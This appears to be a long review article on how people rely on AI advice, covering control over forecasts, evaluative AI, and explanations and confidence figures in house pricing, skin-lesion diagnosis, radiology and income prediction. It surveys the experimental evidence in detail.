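*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, the 2025 experiment on bike rentals, was partly a replication of the test-score studies. Some participants could use the model only if they accepted its predictions unchanged, while others could adjust them by up to 50 bikes. In the first group, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% in the second. Showing people how the model worked made much less difference, with 63.9% choosing it when they could see its workings and 60.2% when they couldn't. That gap could easily be due to chance.

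Being able to adjust the predictions also reduced errors. People who couldn't change them were off by 128 bikes on average, compared with 110 for those who could change them by up to 50 and 100 for those who could change them freely. The last group may have done best because everyone in it saw the model's predictions, while people in the other two groups who refused the model never saw them. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that unlimited adjustment is worse than limited adjustment. The model was off by only about 80 bikes, so most people would have done better to use its predictions unchanged.

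All these experiments let people control what happens to a forecast after the model makes it. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared this outcome control with process control, which lets people help decide how the model works. They only partly reproduced the benefit of outcome control. Process control made people more willing to use the model when they could choose the algorithm that trained it, but not when they could change which inputs it used. Giving people both kinds of control was no better than giving them one.

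This result is strange if people want control to improve the model. Someone without AI training has little basis for choosing a training algorithm, but may know quite well which facts about a student matter. One possible reason is that choosing the algorithm made people feel involved, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

Choosing between models can be useful when people can compare the results. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), business forecasters who choose their own model can be more satisfied and make fewer adjustments afterwards. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they don't always find the best one. A manager can reject a sales forecast that looks absurd without knowing how the software produced it.

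### When control is useful

Control is most likely to improve a decision when the person has information that the model doesn't have, such as a clinician who can examine the patient or a shop manager who knows that the street outside will be closed next week. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve accuracy in such cases, and that tight limits on adjustments may then do harm. The test-score participants had no extra information, because they saw the same nine facts that the model used.

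Extra information is not enough if people can't tell how much weight to give it. Someone who adjusts forecasts for a year without seeing the results can't learn whether the adjustments help. It would help to tell her, for example, that her last 50 changes made the forecasts worse by 3 percentiles on average. She could then adjust forecasts less often while still being free to do so.

A company can test the value of letting people adjust a model's output by comparing the decisions they make with that option, the decisions they make without it, and the model's unaltered output. If people use the model more but their changes don't improve its output, the option mainly helps the model gain acceptance. That may be a good reason to offer it when the model is accurate, but the company shouldn't tell people that they are correcting the model's mistakes.

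People also need to know what happens to their corrections. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) varied whether people received explanations and whether they could give feedback to a model. When the model was poor, people were frustrated to receive explanations without being able to give feedback. This makes sense, because an explanation can show people what is wrong without letting them fix it. People also expected the model to improve, even when they had given no feedback. A "report an error" button should therefore have a label explaining whether a report changes this answer, future answers, or neither.

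Few explanation tools seem to provide such a route from explanation to correction. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, argue that developers often produce explanations and then discard them without acting on them. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 13 said the methods were difficult to fit into existing work. Most respondents still found the methods helpful, but people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer.

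### Evidence for and against each option

Miller thinks the recommendation itself takes control away from people. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends that answer, much as most AI advisers do. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you suggest.

Miller's argument is partly about how people make decisions. Research on experts suggests that they use intuition to find a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each. A recommendation can interrupt this by fixing their attention on one option. Explaining the recommendation doesn't help much, because the explanation is about the model's choice and not the option the person had in mind. Miller therefore proposes "evaluative AI", which lets the person choose which options to examine and gives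 evidence for and against each, without necessarily recommending any.

Of the more than 100 people at one of Miller's talks who said which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. This is weak evidence that they would prefer evaluative AI in practice. Miller mentions an experiment in which the methods that made people think more were more effective but less popular. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

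Miller recommends his approach only for important decisions that come up fairly rarely, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. Choosing a cancer treatment would often qualify. Deciding how to treat a sepsis patient whose blood pressure is falling might not, although the chart of alternative treatments offered clinicians something similar to his approach.

### Pricing houses without a recommendation

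Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 lay people, who judged whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from a calculation known as the weight of evidence. For each feature of the house, it compares how common that feature is among houses in one price category with how common it is among all the others:

weight of evidence = log(frequency in this category ÷ frequency in the other categories)

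Suppose 60% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 20% of the rest. Old houses are then three times as common in the low-priced category as outside it, so being old counts in favour of a low price. If a third of all houses have low prices, the odds of a low price are 1 to 2 before considering age. Multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 2, or a 60% chance. A feature that is less common in a category than outside it has a negative weight and counts against that category. The model adds up the weights of all the features, which assumes that the features are independent within each category.

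One group saw the model's recommended category and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the recommendation. The third saw the evidence for and against all three categories, with no recommendation. Everyone judged 12 houses, chosen so that the model was right about six and wrong about six.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three options |
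|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score penalises wrong answers more when people are confident in them. People who saw evidence on all three options but no recommendation had the best score and took no longer than the others. Hiding the recommendation reduced overreliance by about 20 percentage points, but it also led people to reject many correct outputs. Adding evidence about the other two options prevented most of those rejections. Together, these effects may explain the group's better score. No group saw a recommendation along with evidence on all three options, so we can't tell whether hiding the recommendation is necessary.

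The result depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If the same rates applied to a model that is right about 90 of 100 houses, people shown recommendations would follow about 7 of the 10 wrong outputs and reject 16 of the 90 right ones, making 23 mistakes. People shown evidence on every option would follow 5 wrong outputs and reject 22 right ones, making 27. This comparison favours showing evidence, because it assumes that everyone who rejects a wrong category picks the right one from the other two. On the same assumption, the two approaches would do equally well if the model were right about 76% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because people would probably behave differently with a more accurate model. But hiding a very reliable model's recommendation could easily do more harm than good.

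Le and colleagues then asked another 95 people to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence on all three options used it more often than the other two groups, and some noticed when two options had similar support. But the evidence could also mislead them. For one house, all of it favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the price was actually high. People who see only the model's evidence can choose any option, but they still depend on the model to weigh the evidence properly.

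Miller's argument was largely about control, but the results include no measure of whether people felt more in control. Equal completion times are also only a rough sign of equal effort.

### A less favourable test

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, did not find the same benefit. In the experiment, 375 participants in Germany estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Each participant received no help, a recommendation, evidence for and against, a recommendation with that evidence, or evidence that appeared only when they clicked on it. The last version was the closest to Miller's proposal, because participants could decide what to look at and when.

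People with this version had the worst average Brier score (0.230), followed by people without any help (0.200) and people with only a recommendation (0.173). The differences between the groups were not statistically reliable, so the experiment doesn't establish that evaluative AI made decisions worse, but it gives no sign of an improvement. People who could open the evidence took about 52 seconds per decision, compared with 41 for those who had only a recommendation, and reported about the same mental effort.

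Only 57 of the 91 people who had to click for the evidence opened it in every round. They had little to gain from it, since the model's score was 0.178, not much better than the score of people working alone. The evidence also doesn't seem to have made people think more widely. When describing how they decided, people with no help mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics, such as age or a university degree, while people with evidence on demand mentioned 1.6. Those with evidence on demand may have left some of the thinking to the model, even though it never gave them an answer.

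The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered. The house buyers had three options and saw the evidence automatically, while the income task had two options and a different method of calculating the evidence. Both experiments used lay people, although Miller had mainly expert decisions in mind.

Newer proposals would let people dispute the evidence as well as read it. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests building such systems on computational argumentation, which represents how claims support or attack one another. Different models could contribute arguments, and people could contest them. For example, someone who knows that an old house has just been rebuilt could reject the argument about its age and see whether a low price still looks likely. This would give them real control if the correction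 changed the result and they were right about the house.

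## Skin lesions: written reasons for lay people and physicians

A person has to know something about a subject to dispute a model's evidence, and few people know whether an uneven border on a mole is a sign of cancer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI explains a skin diagnosis to people with and without that knowledge. They ran one experiment with 623 lay people and another with 153 primary care physicians.

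*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 under a new title. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu reports that the main effects of written reasons were a gain of about 13% when the AI was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong. Both figures match the preprint, which has more detailed figures.

### Melanoma or an ordinary mole

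Each lay participant first learned the ABCDE rule, a list of warning signs for melanoma that includes asymmetry, an irregular border and several colours. They then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The photographs came from a pool in which half showed melanomas and half showed dark skin. The researchers chose them so that the AI was right about exactly 10 of the 12 for every participant, which was close to its usual accuracy.

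Participants saw the AI's answer in one of four displays:

- the prediction, with the model's confidence in it
- a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the prediction
- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis as the prediction
- written reasons, in a few short bullet points

Some participants made their own decision, then saw the AI's answer and decided again. Others saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered their decision after the answer disappeared from the screen.

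The written reasons came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images and is now well out of date. A separate image classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's answer and asked it to explain the answer to a lay person. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so its text was an argument for the answer and couldn't show how the classifier had reached it.

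### Larger gains and larger losses

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 83.3%, so it made sense for most people to follow it. The table shows the change in accuracy for each display, in percentage points.

| Display | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
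| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also hurt most when it was wrong. We would expect this if the explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the AI. If they had helped people tell good answers from bad ones, the losses in the last column would have shrunk.

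Only the participants who decided first gave an answer before seeing the AI's, so the table presumably describes them. If so, many of them abandoned a correct answer they had already given.

Nearly all the improvement came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The AI therefore reduced false alarms but did not reliably help people find cancers.

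### When written reasons pay

Written reasons added 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points to the gain from the plain prediction when the AI was right, and 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points to the loss when it was wrong. Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right. The extra gain and the extra loss cancel out when

4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%. Above that accuracy, written reasons lead to more correct answers on average than the plain prediction does. The AI in the experiment was right 83.3% of the time, so it was well above the threshold, and written reasons came out 2.9 points ahead.

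Written reasons also need to beat unaided judgement, because people could do without the AI. By the same calculation, they beat it only if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. The threshold for the plain prediction is about 63%. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, written reasons would be better than the plain prediction, but people would do slightly better still with no AI.

These thresholds are imprecise. The differences of 4.8 and 6.5 points are not statistically reliable individually, and neither is the overall advantage of 2.9 points. There is stronger evidence that written reasons widened the gap between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, by an estimated 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). Adjusting for participants' age, gender and other characteristics changes the 4.8- and 6.5-point differences to 5.1 and 6.2 points and lowers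 the threshold to about 55%.

The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way if the AI were more or less accurate, which might not be true. A less accurate AI would make mistakes on easier photographs, where a lay person is more likely to notice them. People who learned that an app was often wrong would presumably follow it less, although most people who photograph a mole at home never find out whether the app was right. With a very accurate AI, people might stop checking altogether, and each remaining error would then do more harm.

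Current models may well be more accurate. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports that a newer model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than expert dermatologists. Besides lowering average accuracy, a weaker model can widen the accuracy gap between light and dark skin. This happened among physicians in an earlier study by Groh and colleagues, whose AI was right only 47% of the time. Xu and colleagues contrast that result with their own experiment, in which an AI trained to perform about equally well on light and dark skin roughly halved the gap among lay people, from 3.3 points to 1.7.

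### Errors inside an average gain

Suppose people judge 1,200 photographs with the help of an AI that gets 1,000 of them right. Compared with showing the prediction alone, giving written reasons would produce 48 more correct answers where the AI is right and 13 fewer where it is wrong. The company behind the app could truthfully advertise a net gain of 35 correct answers.

But the gains and losses fall on different people and may not be equally important. If the 48 people each avoid an unnecessary clinic visit and the 13 each ignore a melanoma, most of us would reject the trade. In this example, written reasons do more harm than good if an extra error is more than 3.7 times (48 ÷ 13) as bad as an extra correct answer is good.

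The example is deliberately one-sided. In the experiment, the AI made mistakes in both directions, and some of the extra correct answers were for melanomas. But a net gain of 35 doesn't show how many melanomas people missed.

### Why weak reasons persuaded lay people

Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and for how much it could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written reasons raised lay people's accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps and about 9 points more than similar photographs. With good explanations, the formats did not reliably differ. The dermatologists agreed only moderately in their ratings, so the division between good and poor explanations is somewhat uncertain.

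The written reasons rarely contained invented symptoms. More often, they mentioned a real warning sign that was only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI mistook a dysplastic nevus, an unusual-looking but benign mole, for a melanoma. GPT-4V explained that one half of the mole did not match the other. This was true, but it didn't distinguish between the two diagnoses, because dysplastic moles are often asymmetrical too. A lay person could confirm the asymmetry in the photograph and wrongly conclude that the AI was right.

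A dermatologist would know this. The lay participants had just learned a rule that lists asymmetry as a warning sign. The researchers had instructed GPT-4V to follow the same rule, so its reasons used the vocabulary from the lesson, which probably made them sound more authoritative.

GPT-4V's instructions were also one-sided. Xu and colleagues told it to give reasons for the diagnosis, leave out any warning sign without visible evidence, and list only criteria it was certain of. They didn't ask it to mention evidence for the other diagnosis. A lay person shown three reasons for melanoma and none against could easily conclude that there was no evidence against it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have given the text a confident tone.

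They suggest two further reasons why prose persuades. People have to interpret a heat map or compare similar photographs themselves, whereas a written explanation connects what is in the picture to a conclusion for them. Reading "irregular border" may also make an ambiguous edge look irregular. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

When the AI was mistaken, lay people's confidence also matched their accuracy less well with written reasons than with the other displays. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people were more confident in their wrong answers when they had help from a language model. Patients who are sure of a wrong answer have less reason to see a doctor than those who are unsure.

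### Physicians and a harder task

The primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, including eczema, Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin, and typed in their three most likely diagnoses for each. The AI was right on an average of 9.5 of the 12. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and at least one of their three was right 16.1% of the time. With it, those figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

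Physicians gained most from the plain prediction (25.8 points) and least from written reasons (17.7 points), with the other two displays in between. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, which is true of the averages, but a gap of this size could easily be chance with so few physicians.

When the AI was wrong, none of the displays changed the physicians' accuracy much. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected the physicians. They argue that a lay person may form an opinion from the explanation, while a physician checks the explanation against a diagnosis she already has in mind.

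This may be right, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. The physicians were wrong about eight times in nine before they saw the AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one has relied on it too much, but her score stays at zero. The lay task had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer must have abandoned the right one. We therefore can't directly compare the 21-point loss among lay people with the lack of a loss among physicians.

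To separate experience from the difficulty of the task, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted people as "deferential" if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong, and found more such people among the students than among the physicians. This comparison is fairer, but someone can ignore the AI and still get those cases wrong for lack of skill. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate than the rest before they saw the AI (65.8% against 72.5%). People who need help most may well be the easiest to mislead, but part of this difference comes from how the study defines "deferential".

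Written reasons did help physicians in one clear way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without any AI. A physician who knows which of her diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a specialist, which may be more useful than diagnosing a few more photographs correctly.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

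In the apartment experiments, seeing the formula no longer did harm when people made their own estimates first. Xu and colleagues likewise recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but their evidence for this is mixed.

Seeing the AI's answer first made no reliable difference to the final accuracy of lay people or physicians, but it seemed to increase deference. The share of lay people who counted as deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when they saw the AI's answer first, although this difference was not statistically reliable. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those given written reasons. Columbia DBMI describes clinicians as noticeably more likely to defer when they saw the AI first. However, the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four physicians.

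Besides the difference in order between the two procedures, people who decided first could still see the AI's answer when they gave their final answer, while for the others it had already disappeared.

However, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic software improved doctors' accuracy if it made suggestions before they had formed a hypothesis, and did little if the suggestions came later. An early suggestion can bring to mind a disease that the doctor would have overlooked. This can't happen when someone is choosing between "melanoma" and "ordinary mole", because both options are already on the screen. Deciding before seeing the advice is therefore probably a better rule for simple choices than for open-ended diagnosis. But the lay people who lost 21 points seem likely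 to have decided first, and if they did, the rule offers only limited protection.

### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help people make better decisions only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the answer unchecked.

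Five experiments with 731 people tested this using a simulated AI that suggested which of four exits led out of a maze and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could discover the mistake.

In small mazes, the highlighted route did not change overreliance, because people could easily find the way out without it. The researchers expected it to help in medium-sized mazes, but it made no reliable difference there either. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Finding the exit alone was hard in these mazes, while following a coloured line was still fairly easy.

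Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same route but took much more effort to check. People who received them followed the AI's wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. When the display marked in blue the part of the route after it crossed a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion. However, only 15 people saw that version, and a real AI can't usually mark its own mistakes.

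In another experiment, people were less likely to follow wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Someone worried about her own skin has far more to gain from checking than these participants did.

The maze results help to explain why the displays in the mole experiment did not reduce overreliance. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route must be wrong, but nothing in a bulleted list proves that a mole is or isn't a melanoma. A lay person can quickly read the list and check parts of it, such as whether a border is irregular, but she can't tell whether this outweighs everything else in the photograph. A reliable check would require a doctor and possibly a biopsy.

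The similar photographs were also flawed because they always showed the diagnosis that the AI had predicted. A person whose mole the AI had wrongly called a melanoma saw three melanomas and no ordinary moles that might have looked more like hers. Xu and colleagues nevertheless suggest this display for lay people because it encourages comparison. In their experiment, it did slightly more damage than the prediction alone when the AI was wrong, though the difference may be due to chance. Showing the closest examples of both diagnoses would let people compare the two, and would resemble the evidence on every option that helped people judge house prices.

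Neither account fully explains why written reasons seem to have made lay people worse at resisting the AI's mistakes. If the reasons were merely too hard to verify, we would expect people to ignore them and do about as well as with the plain prediction, as they did with the written directions in the mazes. But a medical explanation can persuade someone who has not verified it, while a list of turns sounds no more convincing for being long. An account based on the effort of checking therefore needs to consider that an explanation may make people feel they have already checked.

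### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues found a benefit from written reasons when the readers were specialists. They gave 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of experience, 20 real cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

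- a standard answer with little or no explanation
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, with a short justification for each
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons

Radiologists given step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was right and when to overrule it.

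Part of the advantage came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate, with 80% right compared with 75% for the standard answer. That difference of one case in 20 could account for up to about 5 of the 7.2 points. Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but they had no reliable advantage on the cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong. This last comparison may understate the benefit because it excludes the cases where the formats differed most.

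The radiologists' behaviour doesn't suggest that they became better at catching errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and the standard answer 30.6% of the time. The largest difference was in cases where the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained a mistake. Radiologists accepted 94% of these diagnoses with step-by-step reasons and 81% with the standard answer. This improved their accuracy, but it looks like what happened with the lay people, who also followed correct predictions more often when the reasons were poor.

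The ranked list did worst when the model was wrong. Radiologists followed its top diagnosis 80% of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about diagnoses that aren't on it. This is compatible with the house-price experiment, in which evidence on every option led to the best decisions, because that display covered all three price categories and did not rank them. The radiologists' list might have omitted the right diagnosis, and its order indicated which one to choose.

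A smaller benefit appeared among skin specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added, on a measure that gives equal weight to finding melanomas and recognising harmless lesions. Again, not everyone benefited, as 34 dermatologists improved and 20 got worse.

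These specialists worked in their own field, while the primary care physicians diagnosed unfamiliar conditions from a single photograph. Knowledge of the subject may make written reasons useful, because a specialist can ask whether a stated sign favours one disease over another. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, their AI models and who wrote the reasons. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would have to show the same cases and written reasons to lay people, general physicians and specialists.

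### What lay people could be told instead

A lay person usually has to decide whether to see a doctor, and a diagnosis is only a step towards that decision. Lutton (2026) reports on a randomised experiment in which people identified skin conditions correctly 22.8% of the time with an AI tool and 7.9% with standard methods such as web searches. The tool did not improve their understanding of what to do next. An app could state the next step in a sentence, such as "Show this mole to a doctor within two weeks, even if it doesn't hurt."

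Xu and colleagues suggest presenting the AI's answer to lay people as preliminary information that a professional needs to confirm. In the Columbia article, Xu adds that a good system would help patients arrive at the clinic ready to say what they have noticed, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. The doctor could then supply the knowledge the patient lacks, without first having to talk the patient out of a wrong diagnosis. The experiments did not test either of these designs.

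The researchers also recommend showing lay people how uncertain the AI is about each case. The simplest display in their experiment already included the model's confidence, and people who saw it still lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong.

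## Confidence percentages beside a prediction: income guesses and nurse rotas

No group in the skin-lesion experiment saw the AI's prediction without its confidence figure, so we can't tell what the figure contributed. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) isolated the effect of a model's confidence figure by showing it to some people and hiding it from others.

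### Guessing a stranger's income

The researchers recruited 72 people online, showed them profiles from the 1994 US census, and asked them to guess whether the person in each profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age, education and occupation. Few participants would have known much about incomes, so the researchers added a hint to each fact. Next to the age of a 50-year-old, for example, participants read that about four in ten people of that age earned more than $50,000.

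Participants practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40 more, learning the right answer each time. For each one, they made their own guess, saw some information about the model, and chose whether to keep their guess or use the model's. They earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 for a wrong one.

Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it is right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched how often the model was actually right. They also picked equal numbers of profiles from five bands of confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, to include plenty of doubtful cases. The model was right on 75% of these profiles, and people on their own were right on 65%.

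People used the confidence percentage sensibly. Those who couldn't see it switched to the model's answer about equally often whether the model's confidence was high or low. Compared with them, people who could see it switched much more often when it was above 80%, and perhaps a little less often when it was below 60%. But seeing it didn't make their final answers more accurate.

When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Overruling the model in these cases therefore improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of them. Cases where they agree affect the accuracy of both equally, so whichever of them is more accurate overall must be right in most of the disagreements.

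In this experiment the model was more accurate than people at every confidence level. Its lead was small at the lowest level, because the profiles that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Someone who saw a low figure and went back to her own guess was therefore slightly less likely to be right. At high confidence, people and the model already agreed on most profiles, so switching to the model's answer more often changed few answers.

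A confidence figure should be more useful to someone who knows things the model doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tried to test this by giving half the participants a model that had no data on marital status, which the participants could see. The extra information made no reliable difference, but the model was almost as accurate without marital status as with it (83% against 84% in an earlier test), so seeing it gave participants little advantage. Only 36 people saw the confidence figure and 36 didn't, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

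### Adding explanations to a confidence figure

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people who can already see the model's confidence. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. They chose items on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that there was room for each to correct the other's mistakes.

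The model was right more often when its confidence was higher. In each review task, it was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was highest and on 18 of the other 25. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the prediction and its confidence. The model alone was right 84% of the time. But nobody saw the prediction without its confidence, so the prediction alone may have produced most of the gain.

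Adding explanations did not reliably improve on this. Highlighting the words that counted most towards the prediction left accuracy on beer reviews at 88%, and explanations that a researcher wrote or selected by hand did no better. People accepted more of the model's advice when it came with an explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people did about 5 points better with highlighted words than with the confidence figure alone. Most of these mistakes were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed them and learned to rely on the model less.

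The researchers also tried varying the explanation with the model's confidence. People always saw the words that supported the prediction, and when confidence was low they also saw the words that supported the opposite answer. This made them agree with the model less often on the low-confidence reviews, but it didn't reliably improve their accuracy. Because there were only two possible answers, that means they were rejecting right predictions as well as wrong ones.

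### How a calibrated figure can mislead

Suppose an income model predicts "over $50,000" for 100 people and marks every prediction as 70% likely to be right. A bank employee reads each profile and forms her own view.

| Her view of the prediction | Predictions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason for doubt | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Some reason for doubt | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| **All** | **100** | **70** | **70%** |

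The 70% figure is perfectly calibrated, because 70 of the 100 predictions are right. But it is too low for the 60 predictions she doesn't doubt, 90% of which are right, and too high for the 40 she doubts, 40% of which are right. If she accepts every prediction, she will be right 70 times. If she accepts the 60 she doesn't doubt and rejects the other 40, she will be right 54 + 24 = 78 times. And if her gains and losses mean that she should act only above 80%, she will never act if she relies on the figure, although she should act on the 60 predictions she doesn't doubt.

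She might learn from experience to trust her doubts. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that the pattern can be much harder to learn, because she may need to trust a lower percentage more than a higher one, which hardly anyone would think of doing. Suppose the model marks another set of predictions 60%, and she doubts half of them. Of these, 55% are right when she has doubts and 65% when she has none, so the 60% is calibrated too. When she has doubts, her best policy is now to accept predictions marked 60%, because 55% of them are right, and to reject predictions marked 70%, because only 40% of them are.

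Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the model's figure is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a reasonable guide, but someone who trusts higher figures more can't make the best decisions.

To prevent this, they want the model's figure to be aligned with the person's own confidence. This means that if both the figure and the person's confidence are at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the predicted event should be at least as common in the first group. The doubted predictions in the example break this rule because the share that are right falls from 55% to 40% as the model's figure rises from 60% to 70%.

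One way to align the figure is to calibrate it separately for each level of the person's confidence. The model would then show 90% for the predictions she doesn't doubt and 40% for those she does, instead of 70% for all of them. With a perfectly aligned figure, there is always a best policy in which she trusts higher figures more.

To do this, the system has to ask for the person's judgement before it shows its own figure, and its developers need past cases with known outcomes for every level of confidence. The person also needs to know that the figure already takes her doubts into account, or she may lower it again because of them.

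### Does alignment help?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment between a model's confidence and people's own in 15,063 guesses by 471 Americans on four tasks. The two were best aligned when people identified cities from photographs and worst aligned when they guessed incomes from census data, which Zhang's participants also did. People with the model's advice did better than the model alone only in the city task.

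That fits the theory, but the other tasks fit it less well. People guessing incomes with advice almost equalled the model (79.9% against 80.0%) on a measure of how well judgements separate "yes" cases from "no" cases. On the same measure, people dating paintings fell further behind the model (82.0% against 86.7%), although the confidence figures in that task were better aligned. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence, and the researchers advise caution.

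*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment with 703 people. In each round of a card game, a computer picked one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the chosen card and said how confident they were. They then saw the AI's estimate of the chance that the card was red and could change their guess.

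The AI's figures were equally well calibrated in the three main groups. The researchers varied the alignment by controlling which 21 cards people saw. In the badly aligned group, the cards tended to mislead people in the same direction as the AI. If the pile had more red cards than the AI's figure implied, people also saw too few red cards. In one of the two well-aligned groups, the cards were skewed in the opposite direction from the AI's figure, and in the other they were a fair sample.

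When people's first guess was not the best one available, those in the well-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with it. This supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation of their result, because a confidence figure is most useful to people whose mistakes differ from the model's. But the groups had seen different evidence, so the 15 points don't measure what a company would gain by improving its confidence figures.

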